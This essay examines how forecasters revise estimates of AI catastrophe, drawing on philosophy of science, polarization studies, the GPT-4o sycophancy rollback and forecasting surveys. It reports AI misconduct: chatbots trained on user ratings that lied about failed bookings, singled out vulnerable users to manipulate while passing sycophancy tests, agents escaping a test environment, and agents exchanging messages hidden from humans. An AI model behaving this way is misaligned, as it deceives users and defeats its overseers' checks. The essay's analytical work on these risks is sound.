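Defending a theory against evidence that seems to contradict it is often reasonable. When astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted path, they kept Newton's theory of gravity and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. Astronomers later tried the same defence for an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist.

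Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, built an account of scientific progress around this difference. He held that scientists may protect the central claims of a research programme by changing its secondary assumptions. He called a programme progressive if these changes lead scientists to predict new facts, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if the changes only explain what has already happened.

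People who expect catastrophe have predicted some new facts. Before anyone had built capable AI agents, the thesis of instrumental convergence led them to expect that such systems would seek resources and resist correction. The Institute for Security and Technology has since found early signs of deception and unauthorized acquisition of resources, although researchers went looking for some of these behaviours, which weakens the result. Other claims only accommodate results after the fact. If companies fix a fault and believers reply that a deeper one remains, they protect their theory but predict nothing unless they also say where the deeper fault will appear next.

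Sceptics predicted that people would notice a dangerous system and stop it, and so far people have. But that prediction gave them no reason to expect more than a thousand AI agents to escape a test environment together, as OpenAI's did in 2026. A sceptic can call the escape a lapse in computer security and keep the same estimate of catastrophe. If they also predict that better isolation will end such escapes even as agents become more capable, later escapes could prove that prediction wrong.

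Lakatos set no deadline by which scientists must abandon a degenerating programme, since some recover. His distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes is better for comparing the two camps over several years than for faulting either after one incident.

### Grading evidence by its conclusion

The best-known evidence that people interpret new information to fit their existing opinions is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half of them supporters and half opponents. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one concluding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. For each study, students saw the result, then the methods and criticisms, and then rated the study's quality and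 any change in their own views on scales from −8 to 8.

Supporters of capital punishment rated the pro-deterrence study 1.4 for convincingness and the opposing study −1.8. Opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. After reading both, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment and opponents 1.7 points further against it, so the same mixed evidence had apparently increased their disagreement.

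When students had seen only a study's result, both groups moved towards that result. They moved apart once they had also read the study's details and criticisms of it. Supporters who had read the full case against deterrence even reported a shift of 0.7 points towards capital punishment. News of an AI incident usually comes with plenty of detail to argue over.

Later researchers have disputed the finding of polarization. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got the same pattern, with larger shifts. But they argue that the original design could not support its conclusion, because every student read the same mixed evidence and the study had no control group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence.

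The students in the original study also reported their own change of opinion, which people may be bad at doing. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) observed polarization in such reports, but Guess and Coppock found no replication that showed it by comparing opinions measured before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarization occurs but is infrequent.

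The finding that people grade the studies in a biased way has held up much better than the finding that they polarize. This matters because forecasters are mostly accused of not changing their estimates, rather than of growing more divided. But biased grading does not show that someone has failed to learn, since, as Guess and Coppock note, a person can think a study is poor and still update on it.

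### When opposite conclusions are reasonable

Judging evidence by its conclusion can be rational. Most people would rightly demand stronger evidence from a study reporting that a herb cures cancer than from one reporting that it does nothing. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can follow Bayes' rule exactly, see the same evidence, and update their beliefs in opposite directions.

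In one of their examples, Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime and 80% confident that most experts think it doesn't. Bob is 80% confident of the opposite on both questions. Both assume that a study gets the right answer 90% of the time if the expert consensus is correct, but only 50% of the time if it is wrong, because the researchers' bias interferes.

Alice and Bob now read one study on each side. Conflicting results are more likely when the expert consensus is wrong, so both become more confident that it is wrong. This raises Alice's confidence that the death penalty works from 80% to about 88%, and it raises Bob's confidence that it doesn't by the same amount.

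If Alice and Bob agreed on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, their estimates would have to move in the same direction, whatever those estimates were at the start. Their estimates can diverge only because they disagree about something else that affects the evidence, in this case what the experts believe.

A study of nuclear power is more comparable to AI incidents. Plous (1991), in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same account of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more certain that it was dangerous. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and seen the containment as evidence that the plant was safe, while opponents thought a safe plant would not break down at all. People who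 read that Jason Lemkin recovered his database could likewise disagree about whether the incident is evidence of safety or danger.

Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants in these older studies reasoned this way, only that the results don't rule it out. They tested the idea on 417 people who had to diagnose a patient with one of several invented diseases. Some participants first had to say which of two tests was more likely to be accurate. In the condition where Bayes' rule favoured greater confidence after conflicting test results, 43% of these participants became more certain of their diagnosis, compared with 22% in a control group. Among the other participants, the most common response in that condition was to become less certain.

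Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 people. Again, more participants became surer (45%, against 31% in the control group), but the average change in confidence was about the same in both groups. Participants polarized less than ideal reasoners would have.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst identifies a limit to this defence in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. Alice could not have known in advance that the studies would strengthen her view, because two results on the same side might have weakened it. If she could predict that *any* pair of studies would leave her more confident, she would be violating conservation of expected evidence. A forecaster may therefore reasonably be reassured by one contained incident, but cannot use this defence if they expect every incident,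 contained or not, to reassure them. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that predictable polarization can be rational, but only without the standard assumption that people are always sure what the rational opinion is.

### What argument cannot settle

Argument alone shows that when a forecaster decides after an incident that it doesn't count as evidence, that decision gives no support to the estimate it protects. Outsiders can also reasonably ask two forecasters who interpret an incident differently which background belief they disagree about and what would test it.

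Whether forecasters decide which incidents to exclude only after they happen is an empirical question. If an incident really was uninformative, a stubborn forecaster and a careful one will both report an unchanged estimate. To tell them apart, researchers would need dated records of the rules forecasters stated, their estimates before and after incidents, and their responses to both reassuring and alarming news.

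In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025), political psychologists who disagreed about which political groups are most rigid designed the tests together. They considered 44 measures of rigidity and unanimously accepted only one, how much people update their beliefs in response to evidence. In two studies with 6,181 Americans, people with more extreme politics updated less, but the effects were very small and not fully consistent, and the researchers warned against broad claims. If AI forecasters are similar, an extreme estimate is a poor reason to suspect someone of a closed mind. In a comparable study of AI, believers and sceptics would agree on a possible incident to which they assign different probabilities, and write down in advance what each would conclude if it happened.

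## The case that present harms are part of the route to catastrophe

Defenders and critics of separating present harms from catastrophe have mostly argued about whether those harms are evidence that a catastrophe is coming. Other researchers argue that present harms could help cause one. If they are right, a forecaster who puts a cyberattack and a catastrophe in different categories may be dividing an early stage of a process from its outcome.

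### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Most writing about AI and extinction describes a single overwhelming event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis. Its main example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. The system takes over computers, factories and power supplies, and kills people because they might switch it off. The catastrophe has one source, and each resource the system gains makes it harder to stop.

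Under Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken institutions over many years. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where no single emission matters much but the total does.

She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals can attack infrastructure through insecure household devices, and constant surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Fragile markets crash, people who distrust everything they read resist efforts to restore order, and governments absorbed in their own crises fail to coordinate.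 Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Criminals, companies and governments could do most of the damage in this story with AI tools that obey them. The story doesn't require a superintelligence, or even a misaligned AI, so someone who estimates only the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI can accept all of it without changing their estimate.

One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that modern societies are far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But those economies largely recovered, so the example also supports the objection. Her scenario requires harms to accumulate faster than people repair them. She allows for partial recoveries but assumes that the overall trend is downward, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption.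 For example, if news of the Arup fraud led other firms to confirm large transfers by phone, it made them harder to defraud.

### Current AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, connect present harms to misaligned AI more directly. An existential risk factor, a term they take from the philosopher Toby Ord, may not threaten humanity's survival by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push governments to develop or use weapons of mass destruction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already in use could be a risk factor for nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and permanent dictatorship, as well as for misaligned AI.

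One of their causal paths can start from something as ordinary as a cyberattack:

1. AI makes it easier for one state to attack another's computer networks.
2. Officials in the second state come to see their rival's AI as a threat. A US government commission had already warned that AI was deepening the danger from Russian and Chinese cyberattacks and disinformation.
3. The two states begin to race. The belief that there is a race can be enough to start one, whether or not the rival is really ahead.
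4. Developers cut corners on safety, because precautions slow them down, and international agreements become harder to reach.
5. The corner-cutting continues until someone builds AI with human-level general ability and deploys it without having aligned it.

A forecaster can't exclude this path as they could the blackout scenario, because it ends in misaligned AI. But its effect on an estimate may be small. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a race, and puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 12% if there is one and 7% if there isn't. Their overall estimate is 10%. A cyberattack that raises the chance of a race to 70% raises the estimate to 10.5%, about as much as the deepfake fraud did in the opening example. (These numbers, like those below, are illustrative.)

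Even that change is too large for forecasters who had already accounted for such attacks, and one who gave a 60% chance of a race probably had. Present harms can therefore be part of the route to catastrophe and still rarely give forecasters a reason to revise their estimates.

Such harms can matter even if they don't change estimates of catastrophe. A forecaster may learn nothing about the risk from the latest cyberattack and still believe that preventing the next ten would lower it.

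### The update that flattered users

The present-day harm that is hardest to separate from the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from chatbots that agree with and encourage distressed users. The Raine lawsuit alleges this kind of harm. It can occur without anyone intending it, and the chatbots' behaviour arises from the same training that developers rely on to make AI systems do what they want. Researchers call the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs "sycophancy".

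The best-documented example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their responses with several "reward signals" and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Several changes that had each looked beneficial seem to have combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

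The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good user results. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

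OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much attention to short-term feedback.

### Misalignment or product defect

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, saw this as misalignment. He told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it", and pointed out that OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour include a section against sycophancy. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation to a good post-mortem of a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug".

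Academics also disagree about how to describe sycophancy. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), some treat it as "specification gaming", in which a system exploits a flaw in how its developers reward it, while others prefer the term "agreeableness bias". One pair of researchers switched from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of a paper.

The dispute is partly about whether a chatbot aims at approval or only has a habit of agreeing. If it aims at approval, it should adapt to whatever each user rewards, whereas if it only has the habit, it should agree with nearly everyone.

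In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users tempted by drugs or violence gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, and it soon learned to do so. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and users could not see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip.

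The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to identify them from background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Mixing safety data into the training helped little. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the originals on standard sycophancy tests.

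This behavior looks more goal-directed than habitual. However, the researchers had made the vulnerable users easy to identify by describing them in ways that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Vulnerability is presumably harder to detect in real users, though they do sometimes reward what harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations with the potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

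Many researchers blame sycophancy on this kind of feedback. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if people prefer responses that accept their premises, a reward model trained on their choices learns to score agreement highly, and further training against that reward makes the language model more likely to agree.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the claim on three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. A model usually learns to imitate example answers before it learns from people's preferences. By the end of the imitation stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On requests for personal advice, the test closest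 to the case of a distressed user, all three models' tendency to validate the user emotionally rose sharply at the imitation stage.

These results favour the defect reading, because developers choose the examples and could choose better ones. But larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the examples, so the smaller models may have inherited a tendency to seek approval. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy can pass from one model to another in this way, even through largely neutral data.

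Sycophancy may also be more than one behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models. Even models trained only to predict text shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt said was right, and they shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. That could be a sensible use of evidence. But those models largely kept their answers when a user simply objected, whereas every model with further training gave way more often. When the user named an alternative, most of the models with further training abandoned confident answers about as often as less confident ones.

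This evidence doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because the three small models show where most sycophancy may come from, not what made GPT-4o more sycophantic in April. The April update was a product defect by any ordinary standard. It was also a small instance of misalignment, if a learned tendency that the developer had explicitly forbidden counts as an aim.

### What each answer implies about more capable systems

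If sycophancy is an aim that systems acquire when they are rewarded for approval, it should become more dangerous as they become more capable. A system that understands people better can find better ways to please them, including hiding its mistakes from the people who rate it. Developers would then be relying on human judgement to correct a system that had learned to manipulate that judgement. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that larger models are already more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user believes.

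If the fault is a habit learned from examples, developers can curate the examples and test for the result, and the fault needn't get worse as models become more capable. This is more reassuring, but not entirely, because OpenAI did not foresee what its combined changes would do. A developer who can't predict the effects of training has the same problem with a more capable system, however the fault is classified.

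The evidence on whether sycophancy increases with scale is mixed. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which it grew with the size of Google's PaLM models, and another that found little or none in OpenAI's models before they were trained to follow instructions. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests, so developers can reduce the visible behaviour even as ability grows. But Williams and colleagues' chatbots often did well on such tests. A forecaster should learn much more from a deployed chatbot that singled out vulnerable users and passed its developer's tests than from one that flattered everybody.

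### Control, care and response

An incident like this is evidence about how well developers control their systems, how careful they are under competition, and how well institutions respond when something goes wrong. One of these can raise an estimate of catastrophe while another lowers it.

OpenAI's control was poor. It had a written rule against sycophancy and released a model that broke it.

The company was also careless, since it overrode its testers and had no test for a risk it knew about. It attributes the decision to its reading of the user results and does not mention pressure from rivals, so the case is only indirect evidence about competition. Still, competing companies have a strong reason to release whatever users like.

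The response was much better. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, explained the failure in detail, and promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over doubts about behaviour even when user tests look good. But all of this came from the company that had made the mistake, and ChatGPT was still flattering people in August.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% and assigns likelihood ratios of 1.5 to the failure of control, 1.2 to the careless launch and 0.6 to the response, judging each in light of the others. Their estimate rises to 14.3%, then to 16.7%, and falls back to 10.7%, close to the 10% they would have kept by ignoring the episode.

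An almost unchanged estimate is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster ignored an incident. A more useful question is what they would have estimated if OpenAI had left the update in place. By conservation of expected evidence, that estimate should be above 16.7%.

The response should count for less if it would not work on a more dangerous system. OpenAI could restore the old model because it still had a copy and the new model did nothing to prevent the switch. A system that people could not correct would be harder to replace, though the habit of testing for bad behaviour before a launch might carry over. A forecaster who thinks little would carry over might give the response a ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.6, which would make the final estimate 15.3%.

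### Paths without probabilities

Writers who describe how present harms could lead to catastrophe rarely say how likely it is. Kasirzadeh lists calculating how small risks combine as an unsolved problem. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think that adding numbers to their diagram would be useful but speculative. As a rough substitute, they count how many of six sources of existential risk each effect of AI influences. Tension between states influences five, while surveillance influences only one. They rightly call these conclusions highly uncertain, since an effect that strongly influences one source could matter more than one that weakly influences five.

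A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. As in the sceptics' checkpoint arithmetic, each extra step lowers the chance that all the steps happen.

Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and that the paperclip story is simple only because it leaves out how AI interacts with the rest of society. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. She may be right, but this does not give a forecaster a probability. A better reply is that estimates of decisive catastrophe also rest largely on judgement, and that leaving a path out of a forecast in effect gives it a probability of zero. Many unlikely paths could add up to a substantial risk. For now, these points are a reason to be less certain of an overall estimate, but they do not show how far any particular incident should change it.

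### Causes that may not scale up

A cause that produces many small harms may never produce a large one. Commercial haste leads to faulty toasters as well as faulty chatbots, and nobody expects toasters to end civilization. A catastrophe from misaligned AI would need haste *and* a system that people could not correct, and a chatbot's flattery is weak evidence about whether anyone will build such a system. (Safety engineers face a similar question with precursors, lesser events that share part of their causal path with a major accident.)

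Developers may also take more care when they think the stakes are higher, so carelessness about a chatbot's tone does not necessarily predict carelessness about weapons. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, but it was checking its most advanced models for the ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

But OpenAI's account also shows a weakness in this reply. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with misuse by malicious users. The company also measured deception, but mainly to track its progress, and it seldom used the results to stop a release. Its checks were therefore less strict about what the model might do unprompted, which is where misalignment would most likely appear.

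## What forecasters cite when they do revise their estimates

Few people have publicly answered the same question about AI catastrophe twice, so it is hard to check whether estimates rarely change. The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments) come closest to a long record. Superforecasters' estimates for the next few years seem to have risen sharply since 2022, while their estimates for the whole century have barely changed.

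### Survey estimates in 2022 and 2026

From June to October 2022, the institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Participants estimated, among other things, the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put this at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

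The institute asked a newer panel about a catastrophe of the same size between 19 May and 10 June 2026. A forum post from that August gives the superforecasters' medians as 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. These figures are second-hand, because *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the survey, gives only the experts' medians for this question. If the figures are right, the estimate for 2030 rose tenfold even though half the time had passed, while the estimates for 2050 and 2100 rose by only a fifth and an eighth.

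The forum post describes this as a rise over earlier waves of the same survey, but the closest match is the 2022 tournament, where a different panel spent months discussing the questions and competing for prizes. The experts' median for 2050 was 5% in 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts it at 2% in the new survey. Experts may have become less worried, or the difference may come from who was on each panel, since only 30 experts answered the question in 2022.

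The 2026 survey also closed a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can't show how forecasters reacted to that.

Respondents mostly explained why they thought the risk was high or low, rather than why they had changed their minds. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as much as 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe reached that scale.

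The experts' median estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. If it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by then, the figure is 10%. Suppose a forecaster adopts both numbers, ignores the scenarios in between, and raises the probability of the fast scenario from 25% to 50%. Their overall estimate rises from 4% to 6%, even if no one has been harmed.

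The same forecasters already expect serious harm. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would count as such an event. Someone who held both superforecaster medians and learned only that an event of this kind will happen by 2050 should therefore raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.88% to about 1.3%. A disaster in the next year or two would be more surprising and could justify a bigger change.

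The Forecasting Research Institute has followed the same individuals over time only on a different question, how large AI's overall impact will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters answered in mid-2025 and again about nine months later. Of these, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that. Even so, the share of experts who thought the most likely outcome was a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

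### From 3.38% to 17.42%

The August forum post gives an estimate of 17.42%, up from the 3.38% its author had published a year earlier. It is unusually useful because it includes the calculations.

The calculation starts from eleven claims, any one of which would save humanity if true. For example, human-level AI might not come soon, intelligence might bring moral goodness, or people might notice a misaligned system and stop it in time. The author gives each claim a probability and multiplies the chances that each is false. The result is an inside view, meaning an estimate built from the details of the case, and it rose from 37.5% to 42.2%.

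The author then corrects this figure for outside considerations, such as what other forecasters think, and most of the increase came from this step. In 2025 the corrections had cut the estimate by more than a factor of ten. In 2026 the author simply averaged two numbers, giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.88% for 2050 and 40% to the inside view:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

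The new inside view would have given about 4% with the old correction, while the old inside view would have given about 15.5% with the new one. A year of news about AI therefore accounts for at most a couple of points of the fourteen-point rise, and the rest comes from a change of method.

The author had several reasons for the change. The earlier estimate had put warnings about AI in the same class as failed prophecies of the end of the world, and the author now thought a better class was experts warning that their own field might kill everyone, whose only other member is nuclear weapons. The superforecasters also lost some of their authority. They had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July, so the author cut their weight from 80% to 60%. (The author admits that 60% is largely arbitrary. At 80% the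 final estimate would have been about 9%.)

The last correction relied on the calm of AI developers and government officials, who presumably knew most about the technology. The author now calls that reliance politically naive and adds that insiders are no longer calm. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help slow development.

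The incidents of 2026 changed the author's inside view in both directions. AI agents had broken into other people's databases and exchanged messages designed to be invisible to humans, which made the author a little less hopeful that intelligence brings moral goodness. But the incidents also made the author more hopeful that people would catch a dangerous system in time, because trouble had appeared gradually and companies and officials had responded. The author still put the chance of stopping a misaligned superintelligence at only 30%.

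The incidents may also have had an indirect effect, because some of the insiders' warnings were responses to them. A forecaster who ignores an incident can still be influenced when it changes the opinions of people they trust. This effect is hard to isolate because the author also dropped the correction for another reason, that it had been a mistake from the start. Fixing a mistake in reasoning can change an estimate a great deal without any new evidence about AI.

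### Reasons other researchers have given

Better-known researchers usually explain too little for this kind of breakdown, but their reasons still fall roughly into five categories: what AI can do, how soon it will do more, progress in alignment research, the response of governments and companies, and harm that has already happened.

Forecasters who revise their estimates most often cite AI's capabilities and how soon the danger could arrive. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and warned that the technology was growing more dangerous. He more recently called an estimate of 10% "not unreasonable", but *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) also reports that he said nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Paul Christiano,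 an alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Forecasters cite alignment research much less. The forum author had seen nothing in a year to change their pessimistic view of current techniques. They had become more hopeful about the response to danger, which is similar to Jacob Coxon's view that warning shots had made a slowdown more viable.

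Ajeya Cotra's remark about how close the Hugging Face attack felt to an AI takeover comes nearest to citing harm that has already happened, but it doesn't include a new probability of catastrophe. She and the forum author were alarmed by the behaviour of AI agents. None of these people attributes a revision to a deepfake fraud, a death linked to a chatbot or a deleted database.

Some sceptics have changed their views, and others have refused to give estimates. Eric Schmidt's change of mind between 2016 and 2023 was mainly about malicious use, so it would barely change an estimate of catastrophe from misaligned AI.

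The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the estimates themselves, arguing that no validated model or method produces probabilities of extinction. In 2026 they republished a 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and said in a new introduction that the latest figures are no more rigorous than the old ones. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. An incident can't change the estimate of someone who declines to make one, though it could change their view of which precautions are worthwhile.

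Forecasters who publicly explain their revisions are a small and unrepresentative group. People are more likely to explain a large change than a small one, and those who become less worried have less reason to issue a warning. The reasons people give may also differ from what changed their minds. Anyone who reads about AI every day will find it hard to say whether a new model, a colleague's resignation or a cyberattack changed their estimate.

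### Who changes their mind after reading or discussion

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can ask people for their views before and after giving them something to think about. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. Each read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were a piece by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who worries about alignment, an older warning about dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was the baseline, an ordinary news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

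Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and very different passages produced similar responses.

This is weaker evidence of stubbornness than it looks. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if split evenly, so the study could have missed a modest effect. It also measured agreement with statements rather than probabilities, so someone who raised their estimate from 2% to 4% could still "disagree" that the risk is overstated.

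Field also found that views came in clusters, and that people who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to be less familiar with AI safety research. Among those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 41% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew it well. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety, and a one-time survey can't show which came first.

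Estimates changed more among a live audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

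| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if people who know the arguments have already taken them into account, but also if people who have argued about a subject for years stop listening. The groups started with similar estimates, so the explanation can't be that the experts were already too worried to raise theirs.

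There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers. The speaker is one of the study's two authors, the audience chose to attend a talk about extinction, and some people may have reported more worry because they had just spent an hour hearing reasons to worry. No comparison group heard a different talk. The decline among the experts comes from two people.

Longer discussion has not reliably led informed people to agree. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters had months to persuade each other, with prizes for good reasoning, but they failed to converge in most risk categories, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

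Both Field's experiment and the Harvard study tested arguments, most of them years old. Someone who has heard every argument could still learn from a new incident. To find out whether incidents change estimates, researchers would have to question the same people shortly before and after a real one.

### Changes that a single number hides

The Harvard survey used ranges up to 20 points wide, so an attendee could have gone from 6% to 19%, more than tripling their estimate, and appeared in the results as unchanged. Rounding also hides changes, since a forecaster who reports to the nearest 5% can move from 8% to 12% and report 10% both times. The change produced by a deepfake fraud with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 would never show up in figures this coarse, so the lack of visible change is poor evidence that nobody revised their estimate.

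Comparing surveys can make it look as though researchers have revised their estimates when they haven't. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers with a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites one from December 2024 with a median of 10%. The difference doesn't establish that researchers doubled their estimates in a year, because different people answered and small differences in wording can matter.

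The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) provides a more frequent series, collecting weekly estimates of the probability of various disasters from several leading AI models. It will show whether the models' forecasts change after the next incident, but not whether people's do. The models also search the web before answering, so they may partly repeat what people have published.

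Even frequent and precise estimates of the probability of catastrophe would not show every change in a forecaster's views. The forum author's inside-view estimate of catastrophe rose by less than five points, but their probability of coming close to catastrophe and pulling back rose from about 7% to 15%.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that a single probability hides how much a forecaster doesn't know. Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side in six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. A reader asked for a single probability might reasonably say 1/3, the share of stars among the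 sides they have seen, but that figure doesn't show the gap between 1/6 and 4/6, which measures their ignorance.

For AI, Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is everything except N. The probability depends only on the balance of evidence:

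probability = C / (C + N)

An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance reports a 25% chance of catastrophe, and so does an expert who knows almost nothing, with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996. Two groups with the same Belief in catastrophe can also give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250 if one of them has much more evidence against it.

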